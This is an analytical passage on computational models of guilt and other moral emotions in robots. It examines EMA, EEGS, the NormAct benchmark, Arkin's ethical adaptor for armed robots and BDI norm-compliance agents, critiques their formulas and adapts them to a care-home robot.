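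Marsella and Gratch describe a video of a pigeon that flew through a window while they were filming actors. In 2.6 seconds, one actor seemed to go from surprise to fear, raised her umbrella as if to hit the bird, relaxed, and began to worry about the bird instead. The psychologist Klaus Scherer would explain such a sequence by saying that people check an event in a fixed order, with norms last. Marsella and Gratch think the order depends on how long people take to work out each fact.

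With EMA's approach, the care robot would react in a sensible order without anybody programming that order. The robot can see at once that a woman on the floor needs help, but it needs longer to work out whose fault that is, so it would call a nurse before it had any guilt. Its guilt could also change as it learned more. Suppose it first assumes that she fell because it was late and puts the harm at 5, which makes its guilt 0.8 × (2 + 5) = 5.6. If a motion sensor then shows that she fell much earlier, the robot lowers the harm to 3 and its guilt drops to 4.

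Emotion in EMA leads to coping, which changes the situation, which the agent then appraises again. Some coping is directed at the world, such as making a plan to fix the problem. The rest is directed at the agent's own mind, such as giving up a goal or wishing away an unpleasant belief. Marsella and Gratch included this second kind because people do it, for example when they feel guilty and play down the damage. In a robot, it would be a serious flaw. The easiest way to reduce *b* × (*s* + *h*) is to decide that the delay was hard to foresee, and a robot that could do this would soon have very little guilt. The robot should be able to revise *f* only when it gets new evidence.

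Bölöni, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards a computational model of social norms* that EMA is also limited because it encodes norms only indirectly, as preferences over outcomes. If the resident had been sitting happily in her chair, the late return would produce no guilt unless a designer had added a preference against broken promises. In terms of the worked example, *s* would be zero.

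The evidence for EMA as a theory of human emotion is fairly limited. In earlier work, its output was consistent with what people reported when they imagined slowly developing situations. The pigeon video is only an illustration, and Marsella and Gratch admit that a model with several interacting processes is hard to falsify, because its builder can adjust how the processes interact until the timing fits. These weaknesses matter less to a designer who only wants a useful robot.

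### Filtering the emotion

An event can set off several emotions at once, and a program has to settle on one. In *The Essence of Ethical Reasoning in Robot-Emotion Processing*, Ojha, Williams and Johnston (2017) argue that the program should not simply choose the strongest. For example, if a small child kicks a robot for no reason, rage might be a believable response, but disappointment would be more acceptable.

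Their program, EEGS, first scores an event on seven variables, such as how praiseworthy and how unexpected the act was. From these scores it calculates the intensities of eight emotions: joy, distress, appreciation, reproach, gratitude, anger, liking and disliking. Guilt isn't among them, so although EEGS could react to the visitor who demands the purse, it could react to its own late return only with something like distress.

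The ethical filter uses a list of standards about who may show which emotion to whom. In one example, the robot should not show anger to John (strength 0.8), Paul may (0.25), and David should not (0.5). EEGS counts permissions as positive and prohibitions as negative, and takes the average:

(−0.8 + 0.25 − 0.5) / 3 = −0.35.

It then multiplies this average by the size of the emotion, which is its intensity times a fixed number for how negative or positive that kind of emotion is. It selects the emotion with the highest product.

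Ojha and colleagues included the size of the emotion to deal with cases such as a kind and respected person who suddenly tries to stab one's best friend. Anger is appropriate then, even though the standards oppose it. But multiplying the average by the size makes the filter less likely to choose anger as the anger gets stronger. If the average for anger is −0.35, mild anger of size 0.2 scores −0.07 and fury of size 0.9 scores −0.315. The standards can change if someone keeps misbehaving, but that would be too late to help in a sudden attack.

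To test EEGS, Ojha and colleagues simulated a robot nurse called Lily caring for Rose, who has dementia. A user played Rose, who shouts at Lily, tries to slap her, blocks the door, and eventually apologises. On a scale from −1 to 1, Lily's emotion after the attempted slap was −0.58 when EEGS chose the strongest emotion and −0.20 when it used the ethical filter. After the apology, it was −0.60 without the filter and 0.31 with it. Ojha and colleagues concluded from results like these that the filtered emotions were believable and socially acceptable, though they report no ratings of Lily's reactions by other people.

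Some of the results are also oddly similar across scenarios. In another scenario, a boy insults a companion robot's favourite wrestler, keeps irritating the robot, shouts at it, slaps it and kicks it. With three methods of choosing an emotion, these five actions have 15 values, and 14 of them match the values for Rose's first five actions to two decimal places. Rose's first action was to say good morning, and it's hard to see why a program that appraised what people did would react in exactly the same way to a greeting and an insult.

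Even if the filter worked as intended, it would calm Lily for the wrong reason. Rose is confused when she tries to slap Lily, so she has little control over her actions. An appraisal that accounted for this would produce little anger in the first place, but none of EEGS's seven variables represents control. The filter also determines both Lily's emotional state and the emotion she displays. A better design might separate the two, so that Lily could stay calm with Rose and still treat the attempted slap as something to report to the staff.

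### Learning moral emotions from experience

All these programs need somebody to supply the norms. Bölöni and colleagues describe a logical version of OCC in which a norm is a formula, and another program that starts with a number for how much each action affects a norm, with no account of where the number comes from. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, propose that robots learn right and wrong by watching and interacting with people.

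In the basic scenario, the robot watches one person hit another, who cries out. The robot recognises distress in the victim's voice and face, and lowers the value it gives to hitting, much as if it had hit someone itself and got a bad result. It can also learn to expect more violence from the attacker. The proposal starts with the robot's own bodily needs and builds up to understanding other people's goals, so that the robot could eventually tell whether it is helping or hindering somebody.

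Balkenius and colleagues define shame as the expectation of social punishment, such as scorn, and pride as the expectation of social reward. After the event, the new emotion depends on the difference between what happened and what the robot expected:

new value = actual value − expected value.

If a robot expects a scolding rated −5 but gets a mild complaint rated −2 (the numbers are again invented), the difference of +3 is relief. This calculation closely resembles the prediction error in reinforcement learning, a method by which programs learn from rewards, so engineers would know how to build it.

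The definition of shame is a problem for the care robot, though. If the resident is too polite to complain, the robot will learn to expect no punishment for coming back late, and its shame will fade, leaving it a lot like Haidt's perfectly selfish creature. Watching other people would help only if they reacted to late returns more openly than the resident does.

Balkenius and colleagues acknowledge that their robot could hardly learn why flying a flag upside down is terrible in some communities, since that depends on what the flag symbolises. They also accept that the robot's morals would depend on the people around it while it learned, and that those people may not be good models. They still prefer learning to programming explicit rules, because a robot that has learned a norm from its own experience can recognise the same situation again.

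### Missed norms

A robot that doesn't notice a norm will have no guilt about breaking it, however well it handles the later steps. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI planners follow unstated norms. They built 550 simulated scenes in which a planner gets an ordinary goal, such as reaching a trash bin across the road, and can achieve it with or without breaking a norm. The planner sees a picture that contains the relevant evidence, such as a crosswalk, and chooses a sequence of actions.

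Taken together, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials but followed the norm in 24.7 percent. A broad reminder, such as "follow traffic rules", raised the rate of norm-following to 43.9 percent, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8 percent.

The planners never washed a dish after eating from it or put a mop back after using it unless they were given a hint. In both tasks, the norm requires an action after the goal is complete, when a planner pursuing only its goal has no reason to continue. The same is true of apologising for a late return.

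Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help:

| Extra information | Goal reached (%) | Norm followed (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five general norms from a database of about 150,000 | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| A description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| The exact rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

The database hardly helped, while the description helped almost as much as the rule. This gives some support to Balkenius and colleagues, who worried that explicit rules would have no connection to what a robot perceives. But nobody checked whether the five norms were relevant to the scene, and some of the descriptions nearly give away the answer. For example, the description for a ball in a friend's bedroom includes an instruction to consider whether to go in.

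The 24.7 percent is not an estimate of how often a robot would notice its own violations, because the planners were choosing what to do, and some might have recognised the violation if asked afterwards. The scenes were also synthetic and short, and newer models have since replaced all three planners. The effect of the broad reminder suggests a simple precaution, having the robot check after each task whether it broke any norms.

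### Conflicting norms and mistaken causes

In one *NormAct* task, the planner is lost and has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7 to 92.7 percent, but the share of trials in which the planner both complied and asked somebody fell from 56.0 to 42.7 percent, because many planners avoided interrupting people by not getting directions.

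The formula in the worked example also goes wrong when norms conflict. Suppose the care robot was late because it was helping a resident who was choking. It could foresee the delay (*f* = 0.8) and could have avoided it by letting the resident choke (*a* = 1), so its guilt is still 4, though it was right to help. One solution is to compare its action with the best one available and blame it only for the difference. If it could also have asked a nurse to look in on the woman it had promised to visit, it should have some guilt for not asking and none for staying to help.

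Mistakes about causes are harder to fix. EMA assumes that the agent knows all the relevant facts about the past and present, so it cannot represent uncertainty about when the resident fell. A robot that finds her on the floor could easily conclude that she fell because the robot was late, or that she had only just fallen and the delay did no harm. The robot should probably keep a range of estimates of the harm and get help as if the worst one were true, but wait for better evidence before telling her family that it was to blame.

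Balkenius and colleagues want robots to perceive causes partly from movement, as people do when they watch one object strike another. They cite an experiment in which a model based on physical factors, such as force and distance, predicted 80 percent of people's judgements about which of two harmful acts was more severe. This approach could work well for a slap, but it would help little with the late return, because the robot's wrong was failing to come back, which involves no movement to see.

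### Asking a language model

A designer could skip most of these steps by describing the event to a language model and asking what a person would feel. Rai and colleagues tested how well this works by comparing the answers of six models with those of human participants, using 450 norm violations based on situations from Reddit, such as someone wearing a friend's underwear. The models were predicting other people's emotions, so the test doesn't show whether they have emotion-like states of their own.

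The models' answers about violators were reasonably close to people's. Guilt made up about 22 percent of the emotions that people expected violators to have, and between 19 and 27 percent in the answers of three leading models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. Three smaller open models overestimated it, at 28 to 32 percent.

The models were worse at predicting how observers would respond. People expected family and close friends to share some of the shame and guilt, which made up about 19 percent of these observers' emotions, but the models put this at only 4 to 11 percent. The models also predicted too much punishment. People thought that strangers would do nothing about 60 percent of the time, and that stronger emotions would make a reaction gradually more likely, while several models rated a reaction as almost certain once the emotion was moderately strong. A care robot that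 relied on these models might predict that bystanders would condemn violations that most would ignore.

The human answers are also an imperfect standard, because some scenarios had only three raters, who agreed moderately at best, and people may themselves overestimate how harshly others react. Still, the models linked guilt to shame more closely than people did. A robot that took its emotions from them might choose the wrong emotion even if it got the strength about right, which matters a lot when it has to make amends.

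## Guilt as a limit on what the robot may do

Once a program has calculated how much guilt a robot should have, it needs a rule for how that guilt changes the robot's behavior. A simple rule is to remove the robot's options as its guilt increases, starting with the most dangerous, so that a robot with a lot of guilt can do less damage than one with none.

Ronald Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology built what seems to be the first detailed mechanism of this kind. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) illustrates it with a battlefield robot, though Arkin and Ulam believed it would carry over to eldercare. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes it again, with the formulas and a simulation.

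According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), Arkin's group is generally credited with the first program that reasoned explicitly about ethics, the ethical governor. The governor checks each use of force before the robot carries it out. The adaptor acts afterwards, when an attack that passed the check has done more harm than the robot expected. The adaptor is now of historical interest and was never developed very far. Arkin called it a proof of concept in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), the project's final report to the US Army Research Office. But its design is specific enough to check what each part does.

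### When guilt rises

After firing a weapon, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. It looks at noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings. For each type of damage, guilt rises if

observed damage − predicted damage > *t*,

where the prediction dates from before the attack and *t* is the error that the designer will tolerate. If *t* is zero for noncombatants, one unpredicted death is enough. Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel also raises the robot's guilt.

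Under this rule, guilt depends on the difference between the predicted and actual harm. Suppose the robot predicts that an attack will kill three civilians, the governor permits it, and three civilians die. The difference is zero, so the robot has no guilt. Arkin and colleagues intended something like this, since they wanted guilt to result only from unintentional effects and left the governor to reject attacks that would do too much harm. But foresight increased the care robot's guilt over the vacuuming, whereas in the adaptor a correct prediction removes guilt.

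A robot could therefore avoid guilt by predicting heavy damage every time. But the governor uses the same prediction to choose a weapon, so a high enough estimate would rule out the attack.

The rule also applies in the same way whether or not the robot could have foreseen the deaths. If a family runs into the target area just after the robot releases a bomb, their deaths count the same as deaths the robot could have prevented by looking more carefully.

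### From a probability to an amount

To calculate how much guilt to add, Arkin and colleagues adapted a model by the psychologists Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck, which predicts whether a person will feel guilty in a given situation:

logit(*P*) = *a*(*β* − *θ*).

*P* is the probability of feeling guilty, and logit(*P*) is ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), which turns a probability into a number that can take any value. *β* is the situation's power to induce guilt, and *θ* is the person's threshold for feeling guilty. The weight *a* sets how sharply *P* changes with the gap between *β* and *θ*. If *β* equals *θ*, the probability is 50 percent. If *β* is one unit above *θ*, it is 73 percent when *a* is 1 and 88 percent when *a* is 2.

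The situation's power is itself a weighted sum of components:

*β* = *σ*₁*β*₁ + *σ*₂*β*₂ + … + *τ*,

where each *σ* is the weight of one component and *τ* is a constant. Smits and De Boeck fitted the model to the answers of 268 high school students, who imagined ten situations such as copying someone's homework or having a borrowed jacket stolen. Worrying about what one had done got the largest weight (0.59), followed by wanting to make up for it (0.30) and the sense of having violated a norm (0.25).

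The adaptor drops the logit and treats the right-hand side as an amount:

guilt = *a*(*β* − *θ*).

It also changes what most of the symbols stand for:

| Part of the formula | In Smits and De Boeck's model | In the adaptor |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The probability that a person feels guilty | The guilt to add to the robot's total |
| Components of *β* | Norm violation, worry, the wish to make amends | Friendly casualties; noncombatant casualties; noncombatant casualties and building damage beyond what the target's importance allows |
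| *θ* | A person's threshold | A threshold set for each robot before the mission |
| *a* | How sharply guilt depends on *β* − *θ* | A number from 0 to 1, lower for more important missions |
| *τ* | A scaling constant | Input from the operator |

Unlike a probability, the new quantity is not limited to values between 0 and 1. If *β* is below *θ*, the formula gives negative guilt, which would lower the robot's total. Arkin and colleagues say that the total may only rise, so the program presumably ignores negative results.

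The change to *a* matters more. Lowering *a* in the psychological model moves the probability of guilt towards 50 percent, making guilt more likely in mild situations and less likely in serious ones, whereas in the adaptor it just reduces guilt. Evidence that the original model fits people therefore doesn't support the adaptor's numbers. The adaptor also has no counterpart to worry or the wish to make amends, the two components that mattered most in the students' guilt.

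### Two attacks in simulation

In the published simulation, an unmanned rotorcraft patrols between two zones where it has orders to attack enemy combatants. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. Each weapon has a guilt threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. When the robot's total guilt passes a weapon's threshold, the robot loses that weapon for the rest of the mission. At a total of 100 it loses all of them, though it can still fly reconnaissance.

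In the first zone, the robot bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then discover that two noncombatants have died, and the robot sees that a nearby civilian building is badly damaged. Arkin and colleagues calculate its guilt as

0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75.

The first term is for friendly casualties. There were none, but the weight is infinite so that even one would produce the maximum guilt. The second term counts the two dead noncombatants, with a weight of 1 each. The last two terms are for underestimating the harm to noncombatants and to buildings. The 1 in each is the size of the misjudgement on a rough scale. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75.

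The total is above the threshold for bombs, so the robot has to use missiles in the second zone. It underestimates the damage again, more noncombatants die, and its guilt reaches 100, so it loses the missiles and the gun too.

The printed sum multiplies zero by infinity, which is undefined. In standard computer arithmetic the result is an error value called "not a number", and a test of whether that value exceeds a threshold is always false, so a program that followed the formula literally would never disarm the robot. Arkin and colleagues clearly mean that no friendly casualties should add no guilt, and a separate rule for friendly casualties would fix this. The sum also lacks the threshold *θ*, which was either zero or left out, because 0.75 × 77 alone is 57.75. With a *θ* of 10, the result would have been 50.25.

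They call all the values arbitrary and warn against using them for real missions, so 57.75 doesn't measure how much guilt two deaths deserve. With these weights, though, nearly all the guilt comes from predicting badly. If one person had died instead of two and the misjudgement had been the same size, the guilt would still have been 57.

Arkin wanted guilt to make the harmful event less likely to recur, but in the simulation it recurred in the second attack, at the very next target. Taking away the bombs didn't improve the robot's predictions. It could only make the next mistake smaller and, after two mistakes, prevent a third. The scenario was a demonstration with chosen inputs, so it can't show how often either effect would occur in practice.

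### Less guilt on important missions

The value of *a* depends on how much the mission matters. The same attack would have these results at the three levels that Arkin and colleagues used:

| Importance of the mission | *a* | Guilt after the first attack | Identical attacks needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 3 |

If the threshold for bombs were 50, the robot on the most important mission would keep its bombs after killing the two civilians. Arkin and colleagues write that as importance increases, the adaptor's "response to excessive battlefield carnage begins to decrease".

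One reason to consider a target's importance is that the laws of war tolerate more unintended harm to civilians when the military gain is greater. But the adaptor already allows for this, because the weights of 50 and 25 apply only to harm beyond what the target's importance justified. That harm is excessive by the designers' own definition, yet *a* discounts it because of the target's importance, which has already been counted.

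The discount also doesn't suit a form of guilt that rises when the robot's predictions fail, because the mission's purpose doesn't change how far the robot misjudged the blast or how likely it is to misjudge the next one.

Disarming a robot is a greater loss when the mission matters more, as a commander could point out, but that is a reason to change the thresholds rather than the guilt. Doubling every threshold has the same effect on the weapons as halving the guilt, and anyone who later compared two missions would see the same guilt value for the same harm.

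The infinite weight on friendly deaths makes this worse, because mission importance can't reduce infinite guilt. It reduces the guilt for civilian deaths, but a friendly death disarms the robot however important the mission is. Some officers might defend that priority, but they should have to do so openly rather than have it arise as a side effect of the arithmetic.

### A total that can only rise

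The robot's guilt never falls during a mission. Arkin and colleagues wanted a system that becomes less destructive when outcomes are uncertain or its information is inaccurate, and guilt that only rises has this effect. The robot can't wait for its guilt to fade or regain the use of its bombs by making one careful attack. Unlike agents running EMA, it also can't feel better by deciding that the harm was less serious.

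Once guilt has disarmed the robot completely, it stays disarmed until people have reviewed what happened. Operators may be able to override this, but only if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review. Leaving the decision to rearm the robot to people is the best part of the design, because a robot that has misjudged the damage twice is badly placed to decide whether it can be trusted with a third attack.

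The same feature makes mistakes hard to correct. If ground forces report two deaths and later find both people alive, the robot's guilt does not fall unless an operator intervenes. For an armed robot that is probably acceptable, since a false alarm only makes it attack less. The total also depends on how long the mission lasts, so small errors over a month can add up to as much guilt as a terrible error in an hour.

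Arkin and colleagues planned to use the review to investigate what had caused the guilt and possibly add new prohibitions to the robot's rules. In 2012 they had not yet built this part. Without it, the robot has fewer weapons after a mistake but has learned nothing specific from it.

The adaptor also does nothing for the victims. After the first attack, the rotorcraft flies on to the second zone. Its guilt doesn't lead it to request medics or warn rescuers that a building may collapse.

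### A damage counter with an emotional name

One objection is that the adaptor just counts damage. If a programmer renamed the guilt variable to "damage", the robot would behave the same way.

Arkin and colleagues accept part of this. They explain in a footnote that "guilt" refers to the value of a variable that can modify the robot's behaviour, and that they don't mean the robot experiences guilt as a human might. That rules out only felt guilt, so the variable could still be a functional emotion. The renaming test can't settle whether it is, because changing a label never changes what a program does. A fairer test is to ask how much of guilt's causal role the variable plays.

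The robot's guilt value plays some of the role of guilt. It rises after harm that the robot itself has done, it lasts, and it restricts what the robot does later. However, it doesn't take blame into account or lead the robot to repair the harm. It also isn't tied to a particular act, because the program adds every incident into one number. When that number reaches 100, it serves as a judgment on the robot as a whole, and the robot withdraws from fighting, which looks more like shame.

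Other work from Arkin's group suggests that the formula is a general way of adding up weighted inputs and has little to do with guilt in particular. Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen (2014), in *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, planned a robot to help people with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face so much that caregivers mistake a patient for cold or apathetic. They proposed to calculate the robot's empathy with the same formula, *a*(*β* − *θ*), but with *a* related to how necessary an empathic response is. The robot would express the result through gestures, distance and words, and the result would not remove any of its options.

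The robot in the 2012 paper has no variable for compassion, but Arkin and colleagues contend that it exhibits compassion if it strictly follows the laws of war, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. By the same reasoning, a robot that obeyed a plain limit on damage would exhibit guilt without a variable for it.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Anderson and Anderson, 2019) discusses a dilemma from van Wynsberghe and Robbins that applies to the adaptor. If a moral machine is meant to prevent harm, ordinary safety engineering is enough, but if it is meant to care and have feelings, only a human being will do. The Andersons reply that ethics also involves finding the best action, and that a robot should do this by following a principle, without emotions. This reply doesn't defend the adaptor, which never looks for the best action. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins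 would be right to classify the adaptor as a safety device, like a fuse.

The name "guilt" could also do some harm. Noel Sharkey (not the Amanda Sharkey mentioned earlier), who argued in 2012 for prohibiting autonomous weapons, saw a danger in the language that military researchers and others use to describe robots. A commander who says that the robot felt guilty and stood down describes it as a moral agent, when it stood down because a total passed a threshold that somebody chose. People may be receptive to such descriptions. In a survey that Arkin ran for the same project, 49 percent of respondents thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot, and 40 percent held an autonomous robot responsible for its lethal errors to a significant or very significant extent. The respondents were mostly young, male and well educated. They answered before the adaptor existed, so they probably had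 something richer than a weighted sum in mind.

Arkin and colleagues reply to critics in general that giving a robot a way to disarm itself after unexpected harm is "better than not having provided such a mechanism at all". This is a reasonable defence of the mechanism, at least if having it doesn't make commanders readier to send out robots they would otherwise have held back. But it doesn't justify calling the mechanism guilt, because the mechanism would disarm the robot just as quickly if it were called a damage limit. The objection therefore succeeds against this program. A program that tracked blame and led to repair would have much more of guilt's causal role, so the objection doesn't show that every program for guilt would be a damage counter.

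### The adaptor in the care home

Adapting the design to the care robot requires changing the trigger for guilt as well as the weights. The trigger compares the observed delay with the predicted one. When the robot agreed to vacuum the corridor, it could predict that it would be away for 25 minutes, and it was, so it has no guilt, although it had promised to be back in ten. The robot should compare what happened with what the norm required, which makes it 15 minutes late.

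The formula needs a better use for *a*. If a busy shift counted as an important mission, the robot's guilt would shrink at the times when residents wait longest. It makes more sense to put the robot's blame, *b*, in that place:

guilt = *b*(*β* − *θ*).

Suppose *β* is one point for each minute late plus five points for each unit of harm, and *θ* is 5, which excuses trivial delays. The delay was 15 minutes and the harm was 3, so *β* is 15 + (5 × 3) = 30. With *b* at 0.8, the robot's guilt is 0.8 × (30 − 5) = 20.

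It is less obvious which options the robot should lose. Arkin and Ulam could rank weapons by how destructive they are, and an armed robot that does nothing at least kills nobody. A care robot that does nothing can leave a woman on the floor. If it lifted a resident roughly and then lost the ability to lift, she might have to stay in bed all day. The options to withdraw are the ones that put the robot's promises at risk and that residents can do without:

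| Total guilt above | What the robot may no longer do |
|---|---|
| 15 | Accept optional jobs, such as vacuuming, while a resident is waiting for it |
| 35 | Promise a time without first checking with staff |
| 55 | Be the only one responsible for checking on a resident |

After the late return, the robot's guilt is 20, so it has to decline the next corridor. A second failure of the same size would raise its guilt to 40, and the robot would then have to check with staff before making a promise. No amount of guilt should stop it from calling a nurse or going to someone it has already promised to visit.

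Unlike a military robot, whose mission ends, a care robot works every day. If its guilt could only rise, guilt from small delays would eventually remove everything on the list. Staff could review the total at the end of each shift and decide whether to lower it. Tired staff might reset it every evening without looking, so the robot should show them which incidents the points came from.

Criticism needs more careful handling here than on the battlefield. If every complaint raised the robot's guilt, a resident who disliked the robot could disable it by complaining. The robot should respond to a complaint by checking what happened, and its guilt should depend on what it finds.

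Even with all these changes, the robot would come back late, turn down its next vacuuming job and say nothing to the woman on the floor. To apologise to her and tell the staff about the delay, it would need separate rules, or a form of guilt that adds options as well as removing them. The adaptor also responds only after something has gone wrong, so it would not have stopped the robot from accepting the original vacuuming job.

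## Anticipated guilt and emotion in weighing options

Before agreeing to vacuum the corridor, the care robot could have predicted how much guilt it would have if it came back late, and counted that against taking the job. Anticipated guilt is the guilt an agent predicts it would have if it took an action, and the agent uses this prediction when deciding whether to act.

*Introducing norms in the reasoning cycle of emotional aware Jason agents* (Pérez, Argente and colleagues, 2022) mentions two psychological theories of how emotion affects behaviour. In one, people's current emotions directly cause their behaviour, as when fear makes someone run. In the other, emotion serves as feedback, so people learn which actions lead to which emotions and choose accordingly. Anticipated guilt works as feedback, so a robot that has no guilt at the moment can still use it, provided it can predict guilt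 reasonably well.

### Four links between norms and emotions

Argente, Del Val and colleagues, in *Normative Emotional Agents*, reviewed programs that combine norms with emotions and found four ways to connect them:

1. An agent considers emotion when it decides whether to comply with a norm.
2. Complying with a norm or breaking it produces emotions, both in the agent and in anyone watching.
3. Emotions enforce norms, because shame or other people's contempt acts as a sanction, a reaction that rewards keeping a norm or penalises breaking it.
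4. Emotions help an agent to internalise norms, so that it starts to treat a rule of the group as a principle of its own.

Anticipated emotion matters most for the decision itself, but Argente and colleagues say it also plays a part in internalising norms. An agent that keeps expecting to feel bad about breaking a rule may eventually follow the rule for its own sake. Their example is a taxi driver who jumps the queue at a taxi rank and gets more fares, but whose colleagues despise him for it. He may come to follow norms on principle if their contempt bothers him, or to put himself first on principle if the money pleases him more.

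Of the eight earlier programs that Argente and colleagues compared, four used emotion in deciding whether to comply, five produced emotions after a norm was kept or broken, one used emotions to enforce norms, and none used them to internalise private norms. In the model by Ferreira and colleagues, for example, a violation produces shame, but the shame does not affect the next decision about a norm.

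Simulations provide a little evidence that emotion helps. In one that Argente and colleagues describe, agents searched for scarce food under a norm against attacking any agent that was eating its own food. Agents that also had emotions ended up stronger and attacked less often than agents with the norm alone. This is encouraging, but a designer can't learn much about a care home from a few hand-written rules in a very simple world.

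### A job worth ten points

Suppose that vacuuming the corridor and breaking the promise is worth 10 points to the robot, and that refusing the job and keeping the promise is worth 6. The robot now subtracts its anticipated guilt:

score(vacuum) = 10 − *k* × *g*,

where *g* is the anticipated guilt and *k* is the weight on it. Refusing the job involves no guilt, so it still scores 6. The robot therefore keeps its promise only if *k* × *g* is greater than 4.

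The robot can calculate *g* with the earlier formula for guilt, *b* × (*s* + *h*), setting blame *b* to 0.8 and the seriousness of the broken promise *s* to 2. It doesn't yet know whether the resident will fall, so *h* has to be the harm it expects on average. If she is steady on her feet, *h* might be 0.5 for the annoyance of waiting, which makes *g* 2. If she has fallen twice this month, *h* might be 3, which makes *g* 4.

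| Weight on guilt (*k*) | Score for vacuuming, steady resident | Choice | Score for vacuuming, unsteady resident | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | Vacuum | 8 | Vacuum |
| 1.5 | 7 | Vacuum | 4 | Keep the promise |
| 3 | 4 | Keep the promise | −2 | Keep the promise |

With a weight of 0.5, guilt changes nothing, and with a weight of 3, the robot refuses the job in both cases. It treats the two residents differently only if the weight is between 1 and 2. That range depends on the 10 and the 6. If the home's manager raised the value of vacuuming to 15, the range would become 2.25 to 4.5. A designer therefore can't choose a sensible weight for guilt without knowing how the robot values everything else.

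Anticipated guilt can also be wrong. Suppose the robot predicts a guilt of 2, takes the job and then finds the resident on the floor. Its actual guilt may be 4, and it should use the difference to correct its estimate of how much harm a delay can do.

### Norms and emotions in a BDI agent

A BDI agent is a program that organises its decisions around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It updates its beliefs from what it perceives, works out which desires it could pursue, commits itself to some of them as intentions, and carries out a plan. Taverner, Cordova and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relationship Between Emotions and Norms in Decision-Making Processes*, insert norms and emotions between the plan and the action. Before each action in its plan, their agent does the following:

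1. It finds the norms that currently apply.
2. It predicts its own pride or guilt, and estimates other agents' gratitude or disgust from their past reactions.
3. It combines these with the practical benefits into one score for complying and another for violating.
4. If violating scores higher, it carries out the action. Otherwise it drops the plan.
5. It updates its beliefs and its mood.

The design covers only prohibitions so far. The duty to return in ten minutes is an obligation, which the robot is unlikely to meet by dropping a plan.

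The agent's mood is a number on a pleasure scale from −1 to 1, with guilt at the bottom, calm in the middle and pride at the top. If *m* is the mood, and *p* and *q* are the agent's tendencies towards pride and guilt, the formulas for its anticipated view of itself are

complying: (*m* + *p*)²

violating: 1 − (*m* + *q*)².

The agent multiplies this value, the expected social reaction and the practical benefit by their weights, and adds them up. In the example, two agents consider breaking a speed limit of 60 kilometres per hour, and both would benefit more from speeding (0.75) than from obeying (0.25):

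| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency towards guilt | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on its view of itself | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Weight on social reactions | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight on practical benefit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score for obeying | 2.11 | 0.38 |
| Score for speeding | −0.19 | 0.48 |
| Choice | Obey | Speed |

The road, the rule and the benefit are the same for both agents, so the difference comes entirely from settings that a programmer chose. (The example puts the mood at 0 but calculates with 0.5. Using 0 gives different scores and the same two choices.)

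A more serious mistake is that the formula adds other agents' disgust to the score for violating when it should subtract it. Agent A's concern for what others think adds 0.30 to the score for obeying and 0.38 to the score for speeding. This pushes the agent slightly towards speeding, though it still obeys because of its pride and guilt.

Pérez and colleagues extend Jason, a platform for programming BDI agents. When their agent learns of a norm, it writes a compliant and a non-compliant version of the affected plan and chooses the one with the higher score. In their demonstration, a university requires professors to wear face masks in classrooms. A rebellious professor refuses, but the students' negative reactions gradually make the norm more important to him until he gives in. Outdoors, where there is no rule, the students dislike masks, and a conformist professor learns to take his off.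 The demonstration covers enforcing a norm through emotion and a simple way of learning an unwritten norm.

However, the printed formulas would not produce this story. They are

comply = (1 − *r*) × *A* × (mood − new mood) + importance

break = *r* × (100 − *A*) × (mood + new mood) − importance,

where *r* is rebelliousness and *A* is the percentage of agents that the norm affects. The mask rule affects everyone, so *A* is 100 and rebelliousness disappears from the second formula. With the rule's importance at 50, breaking it scores −50 for any professor. If a professor starts in a neutral mood and complying would raise it to 0.5, complying scores 50*r*, which is never negative. Both professors would put their masks on immediately, and the rebellious one would have the higher score for doing so.

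The mistakes in both papers are easy to fix and don't rule out the general design. But they show that adding emotions to a decision makes an agent's behavior harder to predict, and a designer would have to check many combinations of settings before trusting such a program with residents.

### Self-interest, enforcement and internalised emotion

Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013), in *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*, use three factors that the social theorist Jon Elster offers to explain why people follow norms. Each factor has a value between −1 and 1. The agent complies if the factors' weighted average is above a threshold, here 0.1. If the average is below −0.1, the agent deliberately breaks the norm. Otherwise, it ignores the norm.

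Their example is a program that plans a driver's route and speed. It is probably raining heavily in a crowded area, where the law says to slow down:

| Factor | In the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The driver wants to show off a fast new car | −0.9 |
| Enforcement | Fines in the area are low | 0.25 |
| Internalised emotion | Shame at breaking an important rule, and fear of an accident | 1 |

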